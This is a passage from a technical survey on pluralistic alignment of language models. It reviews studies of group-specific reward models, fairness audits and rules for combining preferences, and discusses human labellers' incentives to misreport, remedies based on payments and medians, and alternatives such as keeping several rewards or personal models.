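| SCPO (filtering and weighting) | 62.7 | 40.6 |
| SCPO, tuned settings | 63.4 | 28.7 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 7 points is for Mexico alone, where accuracy was 67.7% with SCPO and 60.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. The average gain was 0.6 points, or 1.3 with tuned settings. About half of the 1.3-point gain came from comparisons on which the general model already agreed with the country's raters.

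With Tülu 3, a newer reward model with 8 billion parameters, the differences nearly disappeared. The general model scored 62.6%, ordinary fine-tuning 62.9%, weighting alone 63.0% and tuned SCPO 61.8%.

The test sets contain few people. The researchers set aside 15% of each country's users for testing. Li and colleagues count 48 PRISM users in Northern America outside the US, so Canada's result is based on about seven people. In the earlier draft, Mexico's accuracy has a margin of 1.8 points, but this reflects only the order of the training data. Testing on a different small group of Mexican users could change the accuracy by more.

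The disagreements are also a poor guide to what is distinctive about a country. The general model got about 41% of the seven countries' comparisons wrong, but it would probably do nearly as badly on American and British users. In the audit by Li and colleagues, the gap between the best- and worst-matched regions never exceeded 8.1 points. Most of the comparisons in the last column therefore probably reflect individual taste, noise or the general model's mistakes. The SCPO paper warns against reading them as authentic cultural values.

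The researchers also used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions on global issues that records how people in each country answered. They had each reward model score the possible answers, then measured how closely the scores matched the country's distribution of answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average match was 83.0 for the general model and 89.7 with SCPO. The match improved by about 9 points each for Chile, Mexico and Canada, and fell by 0.3 for Australia.

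This test covered only four countries. The researchers left out South Africa, which the dataset lacks, and New Zealand and Israel, where ordinary fine-tuning had done better on PRISM. The comparison doesn't include ordinary fine-tuning, so the gain could come from any training on the country's data. SCPO never combines the country models. It could supply a meta-reward model with group scores, but the results don't show what would happen to Chile's preferences if they were combined with those of the other countries.

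### An audit of nine reward models

Li and colleagues tested how well nine existing reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, match different groups of PRISM users. For each model, they calculated the share of comparisons in each group that the model ranked as the user did, then took the gap between the highest and lowest shares. The table summarises these gaps in percentage points across the nine models.

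| Attribute | Smallest group | Users in it | Median gap | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Sikh | 3 | 10.1 | 7.8–16.1 |
| English proficiency | Basic | 5 | 7.4 | 4.2–11.1 |
| Ethnicity | Indigenous | 8 | 6.0 | 3.5–8.4 |
| Location | Middle East | 43 | 5.8 | 2.7–8.1 |
| Education | Some primary school | 3 | 4.4 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Age | 65 or over | 95 | 4.4 | 1.0–5.4 |
| Employment | Unemployed, not seeking work | 43 | 3.6 | 1.3–5.3 |
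| Marital status | Widowed | 21 | 3.1 | 2.0–7.3 |
| Gender | Non-binary | 20 | 2.3 | 0.8–5.6 |

The gap between the highest and lowest group accuracies tends to be large when some groups are tiny. If a group supplies 100 independent comparisons and the model's true accuracy for it is 60%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points. With ten religious groups, several of them this small, chance alone could produce a gap of 10 points. One model, RISE-Judge, had a 10.1-point gap by religion that was not statistically significant.

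The evidence on location is stronger because the groups are larger and the differences were significant for eight of the nine models. However, the significance test overstates the certainty because it treats every comparison as independent, even though each user supplied about 20 rounds of ratings.

The researchers also propose a repair called FaRM. They asked a language model to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then fine-tuned a reward model to give the different groups' answers equal scores. For answers $a^1$ and $a^2$ written for two groups, the loss is

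$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,a^1) - r_\theta(x,a^2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta^{(0)}\|^2$$

The second term keeps the parameters $\theta$ close to their starting values $\theta^{(0)}$. Without it, a model that gave every response the same score would have a perfect loss.

FaRM cut the average gap across the nine attributes from 5.9 to 3.4 points for a Gemma reward model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for a LLaMA one. But it also lowered average accuracy on standard tests of chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning by 4.6 points for Gemma and 8.6 for LLaMA.

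The gap between groups can shrink without the worst-matched group gaining. If a random 43% of a model's rankings were replaced by coin tosses, its accuracy for every group would move towards 50% and every gap would shrink by 43%, about as much as FaRM achieved. That much noise would have cut Gemma's chat score from 94.4 to about 75, but the score fell only to 88.8, so FaRM probably did more than add noise. Li and colleagues write that agreement rose for poorly matched groups and fell slightly for some well-matched ones, but their results table reports only the average gap.

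### Fine-tuning on one social group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, went beyond reward models and trained policies on different groups' feedback. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, each of whom rated five responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Raters gave differing scores to about 85% of the responses that several people rated.

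The researchers compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants. For each of seven language models, they used DPO to fine-tune a separate policy on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. Policies trained on liberal feedback scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative feedback, and the difference between White and Black feedback was similar. Policies trained on women's feedback scored about 3 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

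These scores are hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini assigned them. Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants had, so the groups seem to apply the term differently. A policy trained on Black participants' feedback may seem more emotionally aware to Black users even if GPT-4o-mini gives it a lower score. The study shows that the choice of raters changes a policy's behaviour, but it does not show which policy each group would prefer.

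The same researchers tested five ways of handling disagreement between raters of the same response. These methods combine people's ratings, not the scores of group reward models. The table shows the change in toxicity relative to a model without fine-tuning, so a more negative number means a bigger reduction.

| Method | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
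| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating provides about three times as much training data as taking one rater's score, which may explain part of its advantage. The extra data can't explain all of the advantage, because averaging also leaves one score per response and did almost as well. An average still changes when a minority of raters objects to a response, whereas a majority vote may not. The result is good evidence that dissenting ratings contain useful information about toxicity. Nobody asked the dissenters whether they were happier with the policy, so the result doesn't show that they were.

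### Combining preferences and asking the participants

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) recruited 3,211 people in the UK, organised them into 746 small groups, and gave each group political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits.

1. Each of the four or five participants in a group wrote a short opinion.
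2. A language model with 70 billion parameters read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements that the group might agree on.
3. A reward model predicted how much each participant would agree with each candidate, given that person's written opinion.
4. A combination rule turned the predictions into one score per candidate, and the system chose the candidate with the highest score.
5. The participants rated the chosen statement on a seven-point scale.

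The reward model works like a separate model for each person, but it needs only a paragraph of that person's opinions instead of a history of comparisons. The rules for combining preferences were the power means described earlier, including the mean, the product and the minimum. The main version used the mean.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of the same language model without fine-tuning more than 70% of the time. The system's statements also received higher ratings from the least satisfied group member. When a question had initially divided a group, every member at least somewhat agreed with one of the system's statements about 41% of the time.

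To test the effect of leaving people out, the researchers generated some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling the participants. Median agreement among those left out fell by an average of 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). They did not rate the writing quality significantly lower, so the statements reflected the particular opinions the system had used. However, the people left out did not necessarily hold minority views, so the experiment measures the effect of exclusion, not of being in the minority.

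In the most relevant experiment, Bakker and colleagues varied the combination rule and found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement within a group. They suggest that statements chosen using the mean already reflected minority views.

There are other possible explanations. All 16 candidates came from a model trained to write consensus statements, so the rules may often have picked the same candidate or similar ones. The candidate chosen by the mean also beat a random one only roughly 59% of the time. The difference between two rules would probably be even smaller and need more participants to detect.

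The scale of the scores could also have hidden an effect. The researchers assumed that scores were comparable between participants, but they trained the reward model on comparisons that each came from one person, which leaves an unknown constant in each person's scores. As with group reward models, these constants could make the minimum rule protect someone who isn't the worst off.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It predicts how each participant would rank the candidate statements and combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule based on pairwise majorities. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system writes a revised one. Rankings don't record how strongly people feel, so if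 three of five people slightly prefer one statement to every other, it wins even if the other two strongly object.

The study by Tessler and colleagues had 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, a summary of the research from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The machine's statements presented the majority position better, but did not differ significantly from the human ones in how much they included the minority position. A statement can include a minority's view without satisfying the people who hold it.

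Both studies concern individuals in small discussion groups, not demographic groups spread across a population. The systems took every participant's opinion as input and generated a new statement for each group. A chatbot with one policy for everyone has to answer without information about who would object, and it can't collect criticism from all the groups before replying. Bakker and colleagues also used the combined score only to choose among finished statements. Training a policy on that score would give the policy far more opportunity to exploit errors in the predictions.

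### Measures that can mislead

Overall accuracy can hide poor results on a minority of cases even when the test covers a single country. Within each country's data, tuned SCPO had the highest overall accuracy but got only 29% of the disagreements with the general model right. A country's average also hides the preferences of minorities within it.

Equality between groups can also be misleading, as the calculation for FaRM shows. Researchers should therefore report each group's accuracy or satisfaction before and after a change, as well as the gap between groups.

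Good reward accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Suppose a minority ranks ten possible responses to a prompt, and a reward model puts their least favourite at the top but the other nine in the right order. It gets 36 of the 45 pairs right, an accuracy of 80%. But with a weak KL penalty, the policy will learn to write the response the minority likes least.

Measures that compare a reward model's scores with survey answers have a different weakness, because they depend on the size of the scores. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) turned the scores of seven reward models into probabilities with a softmax and compared them with people's opinions. The match with all PRISM respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, depending mainly on the reward model. Part of the difference between models can come from how far apart each model's scores are.

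For example, suppose 40% of a group choose answer A, 35% choose B and 25% choose C. One reward model scores them 3, 2 and 1, in the right order, and another scores them 0, 0.1 and 0.2, in reverse order. A softmax converts each model's scores into probabilities, and the match with the group is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions are, from 0 to 1). The first model's match is 0.76 and the second's is 0.88. The second has the higher match because its probabilities are nearly equal, but a policy trained on it would favour the group's least popular answer.

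Using a judge model in place of minority raters adds the judge's own errors. Ali and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but an overall average is weak evidence of how well a judge agrees with a small group. If a minority made up 10% of the people used to check a judge, the judge could disagree with them every time and still reach 90% agreement overall. A judge should at least match the minority's own ratings of the kind of responses that the new policy generates.

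### A test that would isolate the combination rule

A convincing test would change only the combination rule and have members of the minority judge the final policies.

1. Recruit a majority and at least one minority. Divide the members of each group into people who supply training comparisons and people who will only judge the results.
2. Fit one reward model per group, put the scores on a common scale, and change neither step afterwards.
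3. Train a separate policy with each rule, such as the population-weighted mean, the equal-weight mean, the minimum and an adaptive rule. Use the same starting model and prompts, and repeat each training run several times.
4. Train two more policies for comparison, one on a pooled reward model and one on the minority's reward model alone.
5. Show the judges pairs of responses without saying which policy wrote them, and report the win rates separately for each group.

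The policies should end up at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Otherwise a rule that produces larger rewards could win simply because it changed the policy more. The prompts should include many on which the group reward models disagree, since the rules give similar results when the groups agree. Repeating the experiment with less of the minority's training data would show whether a rule still helps when that group's reward model is poor.

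Detecting a win rate of 55% with 80% power takes about 780 independent comparisons. If each judge makes 20 comparisons and the choices of a single judge have a correlation of 0.05, the test needs nearly twice as many comparisons, or almost 80 judges from the minority. PRISM has only 29 Muslim users and 35 Jewish users, and using some of them for training data would leave fewer for the test.

No published study appears to have run this test in full. Bakker and colleagues came closest, because they changed the rule while keeping the reward model the same, and asked the participants for their judgments. However, they did not train a policy with each rule or study an identifiable minority. Srewa and colleagues trained policies with several rules, but used a model's predictions in place of human judges. Ali and colleagues trained policies on real people's feedback, but kept the groups' policies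 separate and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

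## What a single combined reward cannot guarantee

Suppose the groups are well chosen, their reward models are accurate and their scores are comparable. Critics of merging would still object that one reward has to take sides when groups conflict, that social choice theory rules out fair ways of combining preferences, and that groups can lie to get their way. Some would keep several rewards instead.

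### One ranking for each prompt

A combined reward gives each response one number, so it produces a single ranking of the responses to a prompt. When groups disagree, either a compromise or one group's favourite ranks first. In the example used for the fixed rules, the majority scores responses A, B and C at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the minority scores them at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The compromise, B, narrowly wins under the equal-weight mean.

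A policy trained with a KL penalty doesn't always write the winner, since it weights responses by $e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reference model is equally likely to write A, B and C, the trained policy writes C, the minority's favourite, this often:

| Combined reward | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-weighted mean | 26% | 1.2% | under 0.1% |
| Equal-weight mean | 33% | 27% | 0.7% |
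| Minimum | 31% | 4.7% | under 0.1% |

The policy therefore gives a meaningful probability to the minority's favourite only if the gap between the favourite's combined reward and the winner's is small relative to $\beta$. A gap of $2.3\beta$ cuts the favourite's odds against the winner to a tenth of their value under the reference model.

This randomness protects the minority only weakly. Developers choose $\beta$ mainly to keep the policy close to the reference model, and the policy can't direct C to the people who want it. In the middle row, everyone gets C 27% of the time, whether or not they belong to the minority. The trained policy also inherits any bias in the reference model. If the reference model writes A nine times as often as C, the trained policy still does so when the two have equal rewards.

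A developer can use variety more deliberately. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues suggest in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, because any one answer leaves out relevant considerations. They point to voting rules that assign probabilities to answers and others that pick several answers, which a model could list in one response. A single reward can rank such a list first if every group likes it. Users can also say what they want in the prompt, and the reward can then rank responses differently for each request. Neither solution works when a question needs one answer and the user gives no hint of their views.

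### Whether the axioms rule out merging

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test reward models against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the reward ranks the preferred response higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the reward model can represent a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it produces that ranking. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that a linear reward fitted to everyone's comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss can violate both.

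A smaller version of the counterexample has four responses, each described by two features: a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1), c = (0, 0) and d = (−0.01, 0.005). Suppose 60% of people rank them a, b, d, c and the other 40% rank them d, c, b, a. Everyone prefers d to c, but the best-fitting weights on the two features, about 0.19 and 0.13, give c a score of 0 and d a score of about −0.001. The reward therefore ranks c above d.

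This happens because c and d have nearly identical features, so ranking them correctly barely reduces the loss, and the disputed pairs determine the weights. Ge and colleagues note that a Bradley-Terry reward satisfies Pareto optimality when it can give each response any score, so the failure comes from forcing the scores to depend on a few features.

The result doesn't carry over to a weighted sum of group rewards. If every group's model scores d above c and every weight is positive, then

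$$R(d) - R(c) = \sum_u w_u\big[r_u(d) - r_u(c)\big] > 0$$

If the groups' rewards are linear, their sum is also linear, so the limited features can't prevent the model from representing it. In the example, the weights (1, 4) reproduce the larger group's ranking and (−1, 0) the smaller group's. Their equal-weight mean is (0, 2), which scores d at 0.01 and c at 0. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, justify such sums with a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences.

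This guarantee covers the group reward models, which may not match the preferences of the people in the groups. Developers usually fit each group's model with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so the counterexample can occur within a group. If every group's model wrongly ranks c above d, their sum does too. Distilling the combined reward into a student with limited features could also reintroduce the problem.

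A weighted sum can still violate pairwise majority consistency, but a developer who wants to protect a minority may welcome that. In the A, B, C example, 80% of people rank A first, and the axiom requires the reward to rank A first too. The equal-weight mean ranks B first because it gives the minority more influence than a majority vote would.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It considers the responses that some linear reward could rank first, and puts first the one that beats the most others in majority votes. It then fills the remaining places the same way, without reversing any unanimous preference. It also ranks a response first whenever more than half of people do, so a 51% majority would always get its favourite.

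### How groups gain by misreporting

So far the groups have reported their preferences honestly. In the next table, the majority's scores stay the same and the minority changes its report to get C.

| Rule | Minority's report for A, B, C | Combined rewards | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 (true) | 0.50, 0.55, 0.50 | B |
| Equal-weight mean | 0, 0.2, 1 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.60 | C |
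| Minimum | 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 (true) | 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 | B |
| Minimum | −0.5, −0.1, 0.2 | −0.5, −0.1, 0.2 | C |

Under the mean, the minority exaggerates the differences between responses. Under the minimum, it subtracts 0.6 from every score, claiming to be less satisfied with everything. Both strategies raise its true satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.8 and lower the majority's from 0.6 to 0.2. If the majority also exaggerates under the mean, reporting 1, 0.2 and 0 for A, B and C, then A and C tie at 0.5. B drops to 0.2, although it has the highest true total.

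A group can easily exaggerate a preference through comparisons. If the minority's true reward for C is 0.3 above its reward for B, its members would choose C about 57% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. If they always choose C instead, the fitted gap keeps growing until something in the training stops it. Claiming to be less satisfied with everything is harder, because it doesn't change any comparison and works only if the developer also asks for absolute ratings.

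A group can also pretend to dislike what another group wants. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two labellers, each of whom values only one of two features. Response a has half a unit of each feature, and response b has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. If both labellers report honestly, the sum of their rewards favours a, by 1 to 0.75. If the first labeller claims to dislike the second feature as much as the second labeller likes it, that feature cancels out of the sum and b wins. The first labeller's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a single dishonest labeller can eliminate nearly all the welfare that the method of Zhong and colleagues would otherwise achieve.

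Going back to a pooled reward model wouldn't remove the incentive to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that pooling implicitly uses the Borda count, which also gives annotators reasons to misreport.

### Making groups pay for their influence

One remedy is to charge each group for the harm its report does to the others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study a company that trains one model for several paying groups, such as hospitals with different specialties. The company maximises the groups' total reward minus a KL penalty or a similar term. Without payments, a group can almost always gain by lying, for example by giving its least favourite response an even lower score. Let $W_{-u}(\pi)$ be the total reward of every group except $u$ under policy $\pi$, minus the penalty. Group $u$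 then pays

$$p_u = \max_{\pi} W_{-u}(\pi) - W_{-u}(\pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy trained on everyone's reports. This is a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory.

In the example, ignoring the penalty, the majority would choose A and get 0.9 if the minority weren't there. An honest minority changes the result to B, which gives the majority 0.6. The minority pays the difference of 0.3 and keeps 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If it lies to get C, it pays 0.7 and keeps only 0.1.

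Park and colleagues use a similar charge when people state the probability with which they favour each answer. In their example, one person's view of two answers is (0.6, 0.4) and everyone else's is (0.2, 0.8). A rule that takes the minimum for each answer and rescales the results gives (1/3, 2/3). If the first person exaggerates and claims (13/15, 2/15), the result matches their true view of (0.6, 0.4), however many people disagree. Park and colleagues propose choosing the result with the smallest total distance from people's stated views, and charging each person for moving it away from what the others would have chosen. They suggest that a government could collect the charge through taxes, or that an AI company could adjust what it pays each labeller.

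Calculating exact payments requires an extra training run for each group, to find out what the others would have chosen without it. Sun and colleagues offer two shortcuts. The company can compare checkpoints saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may leave the company owing a group money. Neither shortcut works for the product rule or MaxMin-RLHF, because the payment formula requires an objective that adds up the groups' rewards.

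The guarantee also assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same known amount of money to every group. If each unit were worth three times that amount to the minority in the example, the minority would get 3 × 0.8 − 0.7 = 1.7 by lying and 1.2 by being honest. A rich group could therefore buy influence. A minority would also have to pay for the compromise that the equal-weight rule was meant to give it.

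Sun and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to simulate two pairs of groups, including a group that valued harmlessness and a group that valued humour. A group benefited from overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group when there was no charge, but did best by reporting honestly when there was one. Their theory already implied that honesty would be best with the charge, because they saved compute by picking the best policy from a fixed set of merged models. None of these papers tests whether real annotators try to manipulate the reward, or how they would respond to a charge.

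### Rules that resist exaggeration

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments. They estimate how much weight each labeller puts on each feature, then take the median weight for each feature separately. Exaggerating a weight already above the median doesn't change the median. Because the weights are uncertain, the method chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons from each labeller, the most anyone can gain by lying is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. The proof assumes that the policy can adjust each feature independently, for instance by being funnier without being less formal.

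The median is a poor choice for protecting minorities. If 80% of people put a weight of 1 on a feature and 20% put −5 on it, the mean is −0.2 but the median is 1, so the minority has no effect. The bound on how far the policy falls short of the best average welfare includes a term proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$, which is small only when there are many more labellers ($k$) than features ($d$). The bound therefore offers little assurance when the "labellers" are a handful of groups.

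Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without such extra assumptions, any method that fully removes the incentive to lie can do $k$ times worse than the best policy. Suppose each of five groups has a favourite response that is worth 1 to it and nothing to the others, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to all of them. Always following the same group removes the incentive to lie, but gives an average reward of 0.2.

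Choosing a person at random and doing what they want is also safe from manipulation, and gives a 20% minority its way 20% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when rewards are linear and each decision is between two options, a single model can give everyone the same average welfare as this lottery. But a lottery can miss a compromise that would be better for both groups. In the A, B, C example, choosing each group's favourite half the time gives the majority 0.55 and the minority 0.45, while B gives them 0.6 and 0.5.

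### Keeping several rewards

If merging always loses something, a developer could keep a set of rewards and train a policy on each. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes matching the set to the division of opinion. Reward model $j$ has a weight $\alpha_j$ and casts one vote on each pair of responses. The share of votes for $y_1$ is

$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

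and the set is calibrated if this share equals the share of people who prefer $y_1$. When opinion splits 80 to 20, one reward with a weight of 0.8 and another with 0.2 can match it. A single reward can vote only one way. The method needs several people's votes on each pair but no record of who they are. It adds one reward model at a time, fits each to the error that remains, and then recalculates the weights.

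The paper tested sets of up to eight reward models, all based on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets, three of them with human annotators. Sets of two to four models matched the division of opinion on new prompts better than any single ranking could, and the gains tapered off at about six. But a single ranking gives only one vote, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict an 80% preference, although the policy trained on it may not preserve the split.

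Calibration doesn't guarantee a small minority a place in the set. The paper measures the average squared error, which changes little when a small group is left out. If 5% of people disagree with everyone else, leaving them out changes the predicted share from 0.95 to 1 and adds an error of only 0.0025 on the disputed pairs. The paper also offers a way to remove extreme rewards, identified by how often they disagree with the population. If the 5% disagreed with the rest on every pair, their reward would disagree with a randomly chosen person 95% of the time, compared with 5% for the majority's reward, so this step could remove the minority's reward.

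The developer must also decide how to use the policies. The paper suggests showing several answers, letting users pick a policy, or sampling a policy in proportion to its weight. With sampling, members of a 20% minority would get the majority's policy 80% of the time. Letting them choose would serve them better, as long as they know which policy suits them.

### Juries of reward models

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, keeps a reward model for each person and has the models of a sampled jury vote on responses. The personal models share a few reward functions, so adding a person takes little data. For each prompt, the language model writes a varied set of responses, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, the developer can replace old jurors without retraining the language model.

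Because the jurors submit rankings, exaggerating the strength of a preference has no effect, but people can still misreport the order. The jury also gives everyone a single answer, so it too merges preferences, but it does so when the model responds instead of during training.

The choice of voting rule then matters as much as the choice of rule for combining rewards. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which Borda count, instant-runoff voting and the ranked pairs method each produce a different winner.

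Freedman tested juries of 30 simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-written moral priorities. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When the jurors were drawn equally from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On the other two, about gender equality and marriage, the rules that count first-place votes chose the 16th-century jury's favourite, while Borda count and Copeland's method chose the 20th-century jury's. The 21st-century jury's favourites never won, although 21st-century jurors held a third of the seats. These examples use invented voters, but they show that a place on the jury doesn't guarantee influence over the result.

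### Personal models and shared decisions

The approach that combines preferences least is to give each person their own model. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that averaged preferences may not match those of any real user. Some people want a concise definition and others want worked examples, and a model that adapts to each user can satisfy both groups without making anyone worse off. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over models without personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. She also argues that the computing resources required are manageable, because a system can store a small set of extra parameters for each user and serve thousands of these sets from one graphics processor.

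This is a strong argument for differences in style. If one person's short answer doesn't affect anyone else, merging that person's preferences with other people's creates an unnecessary conflict. The argument is weaker for political and moral questions. Gârbacea acknowledges that personal models could trap people in filter bubbles, entrench their current values, or use detailed profiles to manipulate them. Such models also need intimate data, and can infer health or political views from seemingly harmless preferences. Widespread use could leave people with fewer shared facts to argue about. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* limits the number of rewards partly to reduce these risks.

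A shared model can narrow debate too. Gârbacea cites research in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. She attributes this to training on aggregated preferences, although the increase alone doesn't show which part of training caused it.

Gârbacea proposes personalising within limits. Tone, length and technical level can vary freely, value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy, safety and protection of others from harm must be the same for everyone. But people disagree about what counts as harm, so someone still has to combine their views to set the limits.

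Many decisions also have to be shared. A forum can't both remove a post and keep it, and a charity can't send the same food to two places. Wojtowicz and colleagues study the allocation of kidneys and donated food, where the people affected may never use the AI system. Giving each user a personal model in these cases would let whoever operates the system decide for everyone else.

Wojtowicz and colleagues derive methods for making shared decisions that maximise total welfare while limiting harm to any person or group. In the A, B, C example, a developer could require a score of at least 0.4 from each group, which leaves only B. This protects a minority more directly than giving it a larger weight, but only when an acceptable option exists. If the minimum score were 0.55, no single response would qualify, and the developer would have to lower the minimum or decide which group to disappoint.
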